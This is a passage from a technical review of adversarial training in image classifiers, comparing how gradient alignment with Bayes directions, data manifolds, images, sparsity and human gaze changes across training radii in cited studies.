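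Under attack at a radius of 0.346, the ordinary classifier in the top row has an accuracy of 67.3%. The true Bayes direction, (1, 10, 0), reaches 84.9% with no loss of clean accuracy. The most robust classifier reaches 88.0%, but its clean accuracy is 0.7 percentage points lower. Most of the gain in robustness, 17.6 of 20.7 percentage points, therefore comes from removing off-manifold weight. The rest comes from moving away from the Bayes classifier by relying less on the fine feature.

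Kumano's experiments show that gradient-based training can find the direction in the formula. Ten of the data's 100 axes carried information about the class, and the other 90 had a variance of one millionth. The model was a linear transformer, a network that reads labelled examples as part of its input and uses them to classify a new one. Kumano trained it adversarially at an ℓ2 radius of 0.8. With ten layers and plenty of data, the cosine between the model's direction and the best one approached 1.

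With 1,000 labelled examples per task, the adversarially trained model was 94.0% accurate on clean inputs and 77.6% accurate under attack, compared with 98.4% and 45.1% after ordinary training. By the formula above, the exact Bayes classifier for Kumano's data would be 99.3% accurate on clean inputs but only about 5% accurate under attack.

### One sweep, four curves

The second table compares the gradients of the same seven classifiers with four reference directions. The entries are cosines, so 1 means the two directions are identical.

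| Radius ε | Bayes direction (1, 10, 0) | Class-mean difference (1, 0.5, 0) | Bayes direction for data with noise σ = 0.5 | Bayes direction if the third feature were genuine (1, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.379 | 0.666 | 1.000 |
| 0.010 | 0.996 | 0.533 | 0.937 | 0.771 |
| 0.084 | 0.9998 | 0.550 | 0.946 | 0.717 |
| 0.346 | 0.986 | 0.667 | 0.984 | 0.701 |
| 0.690 | 0.758 | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.539 |
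| 1.036 | 0.565 | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.401 |
| 1.118 | 0.534 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.379 |

Similarity to the Bayes direction rises, peaks at a radius of about 0.07 and then falls, while clean accuracy stays level at first and drops later. This is the pattern behind the three regimes of Srinivas and colleagues. But the off-manifold share never rises again, so the fall comes entirely from the gradient turning within the tangent space, away from the fine feature and towards the coarse one. Apart from the small sampling error, each classifier is the best possible one for its radius, so failed training can't explain the fall.

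The similarity between w and the class-mean difference rises steadily as the radius grows. When κ is much larger than the variances in Σ, w is close to μ/κ, which points from one class mean to the other. For photographs, this direction would be the average image of one class minus the average image of the other. The similarity rises for any covariance matrix. A larger radius increases the penalty on the length of w relative to the penalty on the spread of the data, so the best classifier has a larger distance between the class means along w, even though the data are also more spread out in that direction.

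*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the vector connecting the classes as its reference. It proves, for Gaussian data and the worst case over mean vectors, that the robust classifier's gradient can lie closer to this vector than the standard classifier's gradient does. Srinivas and colleagues wanted to use the Bayes classifier's gradient as the reference instead. The same strongly trained classifier can look better aligned than an ordinary one when compared with the vector connecting the classes, but worse when compared with the Bayes gradient.

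The image itself is a third possible reference, and it behaves like the class-mean difference. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that for a linear classifier through the origin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is |x · w|/‖w‖. This is also the length of the image's projection onto the gradient, so robustness and alignment with the image are the same number. In the example, the average projection, counted as positive on the correct side of the boundary, is 1.118 times the cosine in the class-mean column, so it rises from 0.42 to 1.118.

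The noise column shows that the choice of σ determines where the peak is in adversarial training too. The Bayes direction for data with noise σ is the same as the direction of the robust classifier with κ = σ². With σ = 0.5, κ is 0.25 and the peak is at a radius of about 0.46, nearly seven times the radius at which similarity to the noise-free Bayes direction peaks.

The last column is for the case where the classes really do differ by 0.001 on the third axis. The ordinary classifier is then the Bayes classifier, and similarity only falls because any robust training moves the classifier away from it. The feature would be like the beak in the bird-and-insect example of Haldar and colleagues, informative but with little variance. It would raise the best possible accuracy by only 0.004 percentage points, yet removing it turns the Bayes gradient by 45 degrees. A Bayes gradient can therefore depend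 heavily on features that hardly affect accuracy. For photographs, a diffusion model would have to estimate such features very precisely to provide the right reference.

### What the fall depends on

As the radius grows, w turns from the fine feature to the coarse one because their variances differ. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, w points along the estimated mean at every radius, and all the curves are flat. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) that for two equally common classes of this kind, the Bayes classifier is also the most robust one.

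We can also remove only the fall by setting both on-manifold variances to 1 and keeping the third at 0.0001. Similarity to the Bayes direction then starts at 0.11, rises to nearly 1 and stays there. The fall therefore comes from unequal variances within the manifold, while the rise comes from the small variance along the off-manifold axis. More generally, by Kumano's theorem, the standard and robust directions agree if the means are exact and the whole class difference lies along axes of equal variance.

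Natural images do not meet this condition because most of their variance lies in a small fraction of directions, as Melamed and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. To the extent that the linear analysis applies to images, similarity to the noise-free Bayes gradient should fall at large radii.

The adversary's norm also matters. Bhagoji and colleagues show that if the adversary's limit along each axis is proportional to the spread of the data there, the same classifier is best at every radius. With an ℓ∞ adversary, the direction can change even when all variances are equal. Dobriban and colleagues show that the weights of the best linear classifier are then the entries of μ shrunk toward zero by ε, with entries smaller than ε in size set to zero. For μ = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.4, the weights are (0.6, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.96 to the Bayes direction. Above ε = 0.5, only the first weight remains and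 the cosine is 0.89. In the limit, the weight vector points along the single feature with the largest class difference, so the class-mean difference is the limiting direction only for ℓ2 training.

Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, work out when an ℓ∞ adversary leaves the Bayes classifier optimal. If the axes are independent, this requires all nonzero entries of μ to have the same size, which must be at least ε. They consider this unlikely in practice. They also prove that, for a small radius, the loss of clean accuracy grows at most with the square of the radius. Similarly, in the ℓ2 example, raising the radius from 0.010 to 0.084 lowers clean accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Clean accuracy is highest at the Bayes direction, so a small turn away has almost no effect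 on it, and a clear drop appears only after the classifier has turned further.

Accuracy can also fall while the gradient's direction stays fixed, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that the gradient has deteriorated. Dobriban and colleagues consider classes of unequal size with equal variances in all directions. The most robust classifier still has its weights along μ, as the Bayes classifier does, but it moves its threshold in favour of the larger class. In their example, one class makes up 20% of the data, and ‖μ‖ and the variance are both 1. At ε = 0.5, their formulas give a clean accuracy of 86.3% for the most robust classifier and 88.8% for the Bayes classifier.

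### Where the sweep ends

Once the radius reaches ‖μ‖, here 1.118, the adversary can move every image of the first class by −μ and every image of the second by +μ. Both classes then have mean zero and the same spread, so no classifier can tell them apart. Bhagoji and colleagues use this shift in their proof.

Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of how near this limit is. It is still 89.3% as the radius approaches 1.118, although accuracy under attack has dropped to chance. At or beyond this radius, setting all weights to zero minimises a decreasing convex loss, which agrees with the result of Liu and colleagues. The gradient is then zero, so it has no direction to compare with a reference.

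### What carries over to deep networks

The biggest difference is that a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image. The example can therefore show which features a classifier relies on, but not why a gradient should follow the object in a particular image. The example also measures similarity by cosine, and LPIPS might rank the same vectors differently.

The linear example has no optimisation problems either. The worst perturbation has an exact formula and the loss has no false minima, so training fails only when the task itself becomes impossible. By contrast, Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart under PGD attacks, and training stopped converging above an ℓ2 radius of about 1.5, even though their calculated lower bound on the error was still below the network's own error.

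With more than two classes, the most robust classifier can change abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues find that, with three Gaussian classes arranged in a line, it can stop predicting the middle class after a small change in the problem. With ten or 1,000 classes, similar jumps could make an average similarity curve steeper than the smooth two-class formula suggests.

Sampling error is also simpler here than in practice, since it affects only one entry of one mean. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact theory for linear classifiers when the number of training images grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Its model includes several types of feature that differ in how useful and robust they are. The model would suit computing similarity curves with realistic sampling error, though still with a single gradient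 for all images.

Even so, the example suggests a test for deep networks that takes little compute. One could take the gradient of the difference between two classes' logits, average it over many images, and compare the result with the difference between the two classes' average images. If strong ℓ2 training affects a network as it does the linear classifier, the similarity between the two should keep rising at strengths where gradient-score similarity already falls.

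## Sweeps that measure manifold distance, image alignment, sparsity or feature importance

In the linear example, the same sweep produced a peak when the reference was the Bayes direction and a steady rise when it was the difference between the class means. Several groups have run sweeps on deep networks using measures that don't involve the score, and most of their curves rise or level off. These results might contradict the peak in gradient-score similarity that Srinivas and colleagues reported, or the sweeps might have stopped before the strengths at which similarity falls, or measured a property that need not peak.

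### Distance from a learned manifold

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested whether stronger adversarial training moves the loss gradient closer to the data manifold. They estimated the manifold with a VAE-GAN, a generative network whose encoder compresses an image into a short code and whose decoder turns the code back into an image. The code has 10 numbers for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and 128 for CIFAR-10. The distance of a picture x from the manifold is then

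d(x) = ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖₂

Kim and colleagues trained networks at three radii in each norm. They attacked test images with 40 steps of PGD within an ℓ2 radius of 12 and measured d for the attacked images that changed the network's prediction. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so on CIFAR-10 this attack changes each value by about 28 on a 0–255 scale, on average.

On all three datasets, the attacked images lay closer to the manifold for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, and the distance shrank as the training radius grew. Searching for the code whose decoded image was nearest, instead of using the encoder, gave the same result.

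This distance is closely related to the off-manifold share. Suppose the original image lies on the manifold, the manifold is flat nearby, and the VAE-GAN finds the nearest point on it. A perturbation of length 12 with off-manifold share q then puts the image at a distance of 12√q from the manifold. The distance is 11.8 for a share of 96%, the share for a random direction on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 for a share of 50%.

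The distance therefore shows whether a perturbation leaves the manifold, but not which direction it moves along the manifold. Changing the overall brightness of a photograph and turning a cat into a dog could both give a distance near zero. In the linear example, the off-manifold share also fell and did not rise again, while the gradient turned away from the Bayes direction. The shrinking distance supports the first stage of the account by Srinivas and colleagues, in which off-manifold sensitivity falls, and is compatible with a later fall in similarity.

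### Straightening a tilted boundary

Kim and colleagues used an idea from Tanay and Griffin to explain the shrinking distance. An ordinary network's decision boundary can tilt along directions in which the images hardly vary, because the tilt barely affects accuracy. The boundary then passes close to the images, and the shortest path across it leads off the manifold. Kim and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt.

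This was checked on two narrow, two-dimensional clouds of 3,000 points each. One small network was trained normally and two others adversarially, at ℓ2 radii of 0.25 and 0.5. The normally trained network's boundary was tilted, and attacks on it pushed points into empty space. Training at 0.25 reduced the tilt and training at 0.5 reduced it further, so that attacks moved points towards the other cloud.

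This toy task has one direction with large variance and one with small variance. Once the gradient lies along the large-variance direction, there is no second one it could rotate toward. The task can therefore show why alignment rises, but not the kind of fall that occurs in the linear example, where the classifier replaces a fine feature with a coarse one.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the gradient identifies the pixels that matter for classification. They ranked the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image by a network's loss gradient, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a constant, and trained new networks on the altered images. This test is called remove-and-retrain, and a good ranking makes the new networks lose a lot of accuracy. Keep-and-retrain replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good ranking preserves accuracy. The score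 in each test is the area between the accuracy curves for the gradient's ranking and a random ranking.

For ℓ2 training, the radius ranged from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.08, which makes 21 settings. For ℓ∞ training, the appendix gives a range from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002, which would make 201 settings. The 0.4 is probably a misprint for 0.04, which would again make 21.

Both scores rose with the training radius, except in keep-and-retrain for the plain loss gradient of ℓ2-trained networks. That gradient followed the trend once Kim and colleagues multiplied it by the image, pixel by pixel, which also improved scores in general. They observed that ℓ2 training gives smooth, spread-out gradients, while ℓ∞ training gives sparse, broken-up ones. This may be why ℓ∞ gradients are better at identifying the pixels that do not matter.

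The retrained networks are trained from scratch, so they share no weights with the network that supplied the ranking. It is therefore safer to conclude that the gradients of strongly trained networks are better for locating pixels from which another network can learn the class. Kim and colleagues go further and interpret high scores as evidence that the gradient reflects what the network has learned.

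The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, since an outline-like gradient leaves an object-shaped hole in the image. This would help the retrained network, raising the keep-and-retrain score but lowering the remove-and-retrain score, so it can't explain why both rise.

With the same exception, the scores rose almost steadily as accuracy on clean images fell. A network can therefore lose accuracy while its gradient becomes better at marking informative pixels, which makes a drop in accuracy a less reliable sign of excessive robustness.

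### Alignment with the photograph

Etmann and colleagues compared each gradient with the image itself. They define alignment as

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit. In the linear example this projection equals the distance to the decision boundary, and Etmann and colleagues asked how far the connection holds in deep networks.

They varied training strength by changing the weight λ of a penalty on the squared norm of the loss gradient. On ImageNet they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 35 epochs at seven weights from 10⁴ to 10⁷. On MNIST they trained 16 networks with weights from 10 to 180,000, and stopped there because the networks began to degenerate at higher weights. They measured robustness on each of 1,000 images as the size of the smallest successful attack they could find, then plotted median alignment against median robustness.

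On ImageNet, alignment rose over the whole range, and faster towards the end. On MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

The rise in median alignment on ImageNet does not necessarily mean that each gradient looks more like its own photograph. In the ImageNet network that Etmann and colleagues examined, x · g was negative about as often as positive, and an image's alignment did not visibly correlate with its robustness. The median rises because the values of x · g/‖g‖ spread further from zero. A gradient made of broad light and dark patches can produce a wide spread with almost any photograph, since photographs vary mostly in their coarse structure.

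The same effect occurs in the linear example, where the spread of x · w/‖w‖ within a class grows from 0.17 to 0.90 over the sweep, although similarity to the Bayes direction peaks at a radius of only about 0.07. Projecting each gradient onto a different photograph would show how much of the ImageNet rise comes from coarser gradients alone.

### Why alignment levels off on MNIST

Etmann and colleagues explain the levelling with an exact formula. In a ReLU network, every logit equals x · g + β, where β is the total contribution of the biases, the constants that each layer adds. The difference between the top logit and its closest rival has the same form. Dividing this difference by the length of its gradient gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

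Suppose the difference is 12 and its gradient g has length 5, so the estimated distance is 2.4. If the whole difference comes from x · g, the alignment is also 2.4. If half of it comes from the biases, the alignment is only 1.2, although the network is just as robust. A network can therefore become more robust without becoming more aligned.

On MNIST, x · g accounted for nearly all of the difference between the logits up to a median distance of about 2.4. Beyond that, its contribution quickly dropped below half, and alignment stopped rising at about the same distance. On ImageNet, its contribution grew from about 40% to almost 100%. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the highly nonlinear ImageNet networks more linear, while it makes the shallow MNIST networks rely more on constants.

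The plateau can therefore occur without the network losing useful features, so it is weak evidence for the start of an excessive regime. The MNIST sweep also can't show a later fall, because Etmann and colleagues left out the strengths at which networks degenerate, where Srinivas and colleagues see both accuracy and similarity decline.

### Sparsity under ℓ∞ training

A gradient is sparse if a few pixels account for most of it. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, 2026) measured sparsity in ResNet-18s they trained on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ radii, with five seeds and a fixed weight decay. They also measured it in ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s from the public collection of Salman and colleagues.

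As the radius grew, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell and the fraction of entries below a fixed threshold rose. This rise is partly a result of the smaller norm, because shrinking a gradient pushes more entries below the threshold even if its visual pattern stays the same. For one pair of ImageNet ResNet-50s, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report an average ℓ1 norm of 3,013 after ordinary training and 57 after adversarial training.

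Lunk and colleagues therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on the gradient's length:

( √d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ ) / ( √d − 1 )

Here d is the number of entries. The measure is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. For (3, 4, 0, 0), the ℓ1 norm is 7 and the ℓ2 norm is 5, which gives (2 − 1.4)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ radius on both datasets. Under ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10 it changed little, falling slightly, although accuracy and the ℓ1 norm changed with the radius.

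This difference is consistent with the penalties at small radii, where the ℓ1 penalty of ℓ∞ training favours a few large entries over many small ones and the ℓ2 penalty does not.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) works out this effect for one-layer networks. Each feature has a strength, its average agreement with the label. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift every feature by ε against the correct class, so a feature weaker than ε does more harm than good. Chalasani and colleagues show that adversarial training shrinks the weights of such features at an average rate proportional to how far ε exceeds their strength. In deep image classifiers, they found that adversarial training gave much sparser explanations than an ℓ1 penalty on the weights at comparable accuracy.

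A gradient can keep getting sparser while it moves away from the Bayes gradient, as in the earlier two-feature example of ℓ∞ training with equal variances and μ = (1, 0.5).

| ℓ∞ radius | Weights | Hoyer sparsity | Cosine with the Bayes direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| between 0.5 and 1 | only the first is nonzero | 1 | 0.89 |

Higher sparsity is therefore not evidence of greater similarity to the score, and researchers disagree about whether it is desirable. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) treats the concentration as a problem to reduce. It uses the Gini index, which is also 0 for equal entries and approaches 1 when a single entry dominates. The paper applies the index to integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a line from a blank image to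 the photograph and multiply by the pixel values. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the index rose from 0.633 after ordinary training to 0.936 after PGD training. Input gradient distillation, the paper's remedy, lowered it to 0.829.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also report sparser gradients after ℓ∞ training, but they used only one radius per dataset. The Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 at a stated radius of 0.1, and from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 1/255. The gain was larger at the larger radius, but the images and architectures also differed, so the two results are not a sweep over radius.

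### A theorem about vanishing radii

Lunk and colleagues also prove a theorem about a close variant of adversarial training with weight decay, for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. In the theorem, the number of training images n and the number of hidden units grow without limit, while the radius ε and the weight decay shrink to zero in fixed proportion to each other. The radius has to shrink slowly, for example as n^(−1/3) when there are as many hidden units as images.

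Under these conditions, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a Bayes classifier. Among all Bayes classifiers f, the limit has the smallest value of

∫ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ p(x) dx + α[f]

Here p is the density of the images, [f] measures how large the weights have to be to represent f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to radius. For ℓ2 training, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ1 norm.

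The choice between Bayes classifiers matters only if there are several, as in Lunk and colleagues' example of points in a square. Both labels are equally likely in a central region of the square, so either answer is equally good there. Ordinary training on 1,000 points produced a jagged boundary through this region. Training against an ℓ∞ adversary produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, and training against an ℓ2 adversary produced a short, roughly diagonal one.

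The theorem assumes that images can occur everywhere in the domain. Since cross-entropy is strictly convex, at most one function then minimises the expected loss. The theorem's assumptions exclude the case of photographs, where the functions that minimise the loss can differ, mainly off the data manifold, because no images occur there.

The theorem also covers a different limit from the experiments. In the caption to their opening pictures, Lunk and colleagues write that the gradient maps converge to a sparse one as the radius decreases, while ordinary training gives a noisy map. In their measurements, however, sparsity increases with the radius. Both can be true if small radii already give sparser gradients than ordinary training, and larger radii give even sparser ones. But the theorem applies only when the dataset and the network grow as the radius shrinks. The experiments keep both fixed,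 so the training objective approaches the ordinary one as the radius shrinks, and there is no general reason to expect a sparse limit.

For a sweep, the measured trend is a better guide than the theorem, because the theorem describes what happens as the radius approaches zero and doesn't cover strong training.

Lunk and colleagues also computed the gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. These gradients were also sparser and more structured in the robust networks than in the ordinary network. Some of the visible structure therefore appears whichever class the gradient is computed for, so the structure can't all be evidence for the correct class.

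### Stability along an attack path

In work on attacks, "gradient alignment" can mean that the gradient keeps its direction from one step to the next. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured this as the cosine between successive gradients for small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.2, with pixels between 0 and 1. Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network with 20 steps of PGD at radius 0.1.

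At the first step, the average cosine was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. These figures are far apart, although the abstract describes the alignment patterns of the robust networks as similar. The network trained at 0.2 had the less stable gradient and was also more robust, keeping 68.24% accuracy against attacks of 0.2, compared with 8.35% for the network trained at 0.1.

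This cosine does not involve any image, score or human judgement. A network whose gradient was the same noise pattern at every input would get a cosine of 1. The drop from 0.758 to 0.198 therefore does not show that perceptual alignment fell, and two radii are too few to establish a curve.

Even so, the drop is a warning about strong training, because the gradient at a photograph may differ greatly from the gradient a short step away. If it does, comparing the gradient with the score at a single point could understate what the network has learned, and averaging the gradient over a few slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison would restore the similarity for strongly trained networks.

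Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made gradient maps more stable by one measure and less stable by another. Adding random noise to the image changed the maps less after adversarial training. But relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 (lower is better). Part of this increase may come from a smaller denominator. For example, if a map changes by 30%, the ratio is 3 when the logits move by 0.1, but 6 when a more robust network's logits move by only 0.05.

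### More robustness at the same radius

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, including an ordinary one with no robustness. The networks differ in architecture, training method and training data, but the paper does not vary the training radius. Its plots use accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 as the horizontal axis.

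The study defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, the team started from random noise and followed the gradient until the confidence exceeded 90%. They estimated the dimension of the samples from their variances λᵢ along independent directions, using (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². Two equal variances give a dimension of 2, while variances of 1 and 0.01 give 1.02.

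For an ordinary network, the perceptual manifold had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. For the most robust networks it had about 250, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. Most samples looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for the most robust networks, and only in the classes whose manifolds had the fewest dimensions.

The method itself produces part of this correlation. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples are almost pure noise and vary in nearly every direction. A robust network requires a much larger change, which leaves less of the noise. The recognisable samples are better evidence of perceptual alignment, because following the gradient that far could have produced only noise.

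These results are consistent with alignment peaking at some training radius. Better methods and more data can raise robust accuracy at 8/255 without lowering clean accuracy, whereas increasing the radius far enough lowers clean accuracy, as in the networks of Shaeiri and colleagues. Alignment could therefore keep improving as networks become more robust at a fixed radius, but still fall when the radius becomes too large for a given network and training method.

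### How far the radii reach

Converting each radius to an average change per pixel value makes the ranges easier to compare. The table lists the converted values for Kim and colleagues' largest training radii, which were halved first because the pixels run from −1 to 1.

| Measure and images | Norm | Largest stated radius | Brightness steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold distance, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2 | 4 | 18 |
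| Manifold distance, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 26 |
| Manifold distance, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Manifold distance, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.02 | 2.6 |
| Retraining scores, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Retraining scores, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.04, assuming a misprint | 5.1 |

Srinivas and colleagues do not list the radius at which their similarity peaks, so clean accuracy is the best basis for comparing their results with other studies, because it drops steeply where their similarity falls. The CIFAR-10 networks of Shaeiri and colleagues lost more than half of their clean accuracy between 16/255 and 32/255. The CIFAR-10 sweeps of Kim and colleagues stop at about 5/255, so they probably end before the steep drop. However, their network was small, with 73.6% accuracy after ordinary training, and may have lost accuracy at a smaller radius.

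The range for MNIST is wider, but digits also tolerate much larger perturbations. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network at 0.4, or 102 brightness steps, and it remained accurate on clean digits.

The maximum ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 is probably a misprint for 0.04, given the number of settings and the much smaller radii in the manifold experiment, and the public code should make it possible to check. The difference matters because a radius of 0.4 would extend the retraining sweep to 51 brightness steps, well past the point where the accuracy of Shaeiri's networks collapsed. A steady rise over that range would be strong evidence that the gradient still identifies informative pixels under extreme training.

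The effective radius in Bhusal and colleagues' experiment may have been smaller than the stated one. They give a radius of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with pixels between 0 and 1, which is 25.5/255. But their network has 80.5% clean accuracy and 54.3% accuracy under attack, which is closer to what Shaeiri and colleagues obtained at 8/255.

No fixed rule converts the penalty weights used by Etmann and colleagues to a perturbation radius. The ImageNet networks that Lunk and colleagues tested come from the same collection that Srinivas and colleagues used. Srinivas and colleagues found only a rise in gradient-score similarity, and a rise in sparsity in these networks does not conflict with that result.

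### Which measures could contradict the peak

Alignment does decline on some other measures. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) reports very noisy gradient maps at the largest radii. Gong and colleagues found slightly less overlap with human gaze at their strongest setting than at a moderate one.

The linear examples show that three of the steadily rising measures (manifold distance, image alignment and sparsity) could keep their trends while a gradient turns away from the Bayes gradient. Longer sweeps would therefore not refute the peak even if these measures never reversed.

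The retraining scores are a better test because they depend on whether the gradient highlights pixels that carry information about the class. If very strong adversarial training makes a network ignore useful features, as in the excessive-robustness account, its gradient should become worse at highlighting those pixels. Scores that kept rising as accuracy collapsed would be hard to reconcile with that account. A fall would support it, provided that the networks had trained properly.

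## Sweeps compared with human judgement and gaze

Perceptual alignment concerns what people recognise, but LPIPS only approximates human judgement, and the measures in the previous sweeps involve no people. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues noted that claims about the human alignment of robust vision networks rested mostly on visualisations. In a few sweeps, researchers have used human responses to assess alignment, by judging gradients by eye, comparing them with where experts look, or asking participants to name what an altered photograph shows.

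### Skin lesions judged by eye

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 2,400 photographs of skin lesions, 800 each of melanoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis. They used seven-step PGD with ℓ2 radii up to 9 on 224 × 224 pixel images. They displayed each gradient as a saliency map, which shows how large the gradient is at each pixel. For each map, they summed the gradient's absolute values over the three colour channels, capped the top 1% and stretched the result to the full brightness range. The map would therefore look the same if the gradient only got shorter as the radius grew.

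They counted a map as good if its bright areas lay on the lesion and not on the surrounding skin. In their appendix, they put the best radius between 3 and 5 and describe the maps as very noisy from 8 upwards. But in a figure caption, they favour radii of 4 and 7 and describe the map at 9 as starting to show noise but still aligned with the lesion. In both accounts the maps get worse near the top of the range, but the accounts differ on how soon and how badly.

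Margeloiu and colleagues also suggest that each image has its own best radius, because the network trained at radius 4 gave clear maps for three lesions and a noisy one for a fourth. Chance variation between training runs is a simpler explanation, since retraining a network with only the random seed changed altered its maps noticeably. If each radius is represented by one network, the radius that gives the clearest map can differ between lesions by luck, even if several radii are equally good on average.

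Two other ways of explaining the networks' predictions gave different best radii. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the predicted probability drops. Its maps looked best at a radius of 4.5 and incoherent at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer, looked best at 1.5. Some radius will always look best when several noisy candidates are compared, so these results add little support for a true optimum.

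In a more informative experiment, the team took a network trained at radius 3 and fine-tuned its later layers on clean images with a small learning rate. Retraining the last three of its five groups of layers raised accuracy by three percentage points and made the saliency maps less noisy. The retrained network was probably less robust than the original, so its clearer maps suggest that some of the noise came from the robust training of the later layers.

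### Boxes around birds

Even very weak adversarial training can make gradients recognisable, without making the network very robust or reducing its accuracy on clean images. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and judged the gradients to match the image at all four. The network trained at 1/255 had an accuracy of 90.95% on clean images, compared with 90.88% after ordinary training, but only 4.53% under an attack of radius 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 had an accuracy of 87.25% on clean images and 47.37% under the same attack.

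Aggarwal and colleagues also tested how well networks locate birds in CUB, a collection of photographs covering 200 species. They derived a box from each network's heatmap and compared it with a reference box around the bird. The derived box counted as correct if its overlap with the reference box was more than half of the area the two covered together.

| Training radius | Bird located | Bird located and species correct | Species correct |
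|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.37% | 50.0% | 81.12% |
| 0.5 | 77.93% | 61.03% | 78.69% |
| 1 | 74.55% | 55.89% | 75.88% |
| 2 | 69.93% | 50.10% | 70.02% |

The "bird located" column rises by 17.6 points and then falls by 8.0. This column does not require the correct species, so misclassification alone does not explain the fall. CUB has 5,790 test images, so the chance error from the choice of images is only about 0.6 points per entry. The best radius is the smallest one tested, so the true peak could be at an even smaller one.

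The paper doesn't specify how it computes the heatmaps, which may reflect the network's later layers more than its pixel gradients. It also doesn't give the norm for these radii. The norm is probably ℓ2, which the paper uses for another experiment on images of this size.

### Where experts look

Gong and colleagues used the same bird collection, with added records of where experts looked while classifying the birds. They took the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients and the 5% that the experts looked at most, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. They repeated this with the top 10%. Pixels chosen at random would give overlaps of about 5% and 10%.

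| Strength ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top 5% | 33.42% | 32.92% | 33.52% | 34.22% | 31.83% |
| Overlap of top 10% | 41.81% | 41.11% | 40.89% | 42.05% | 39.84% |

In the theory behind this training, ε is not a limit on the size of the perturbation. The adversary can make a perturbation δ of any length, but pays a cost for it, and maximises

L(x + δ) − ‖δ‖²/(4ε)

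Where the loss is nearly linear with gradient g, the best perturbation is δ = 2εg, which raises this quantity by ε‖g‖². The strength ε is therefore the weight of a penalty on the squared gradient norm. For example, if g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.6, 0.8). It adds 5 to the loss, and the penalty on the perturbation subtracts 2.5, for a net gain of 2.5.

In their bird experiments, however, Gong and colleagues rescaled the gradient to length one before multiplying it by ε, to stabilise training. If they also did this in the plain ℓ2 runs, ε works roughly like an ordinary ℓ2 radius, measured on pixels divided by their standard deviation. A strength of 5 would then allow an average change of only about 0.4 brightness steps out of 255 on their 448 × 448 images.

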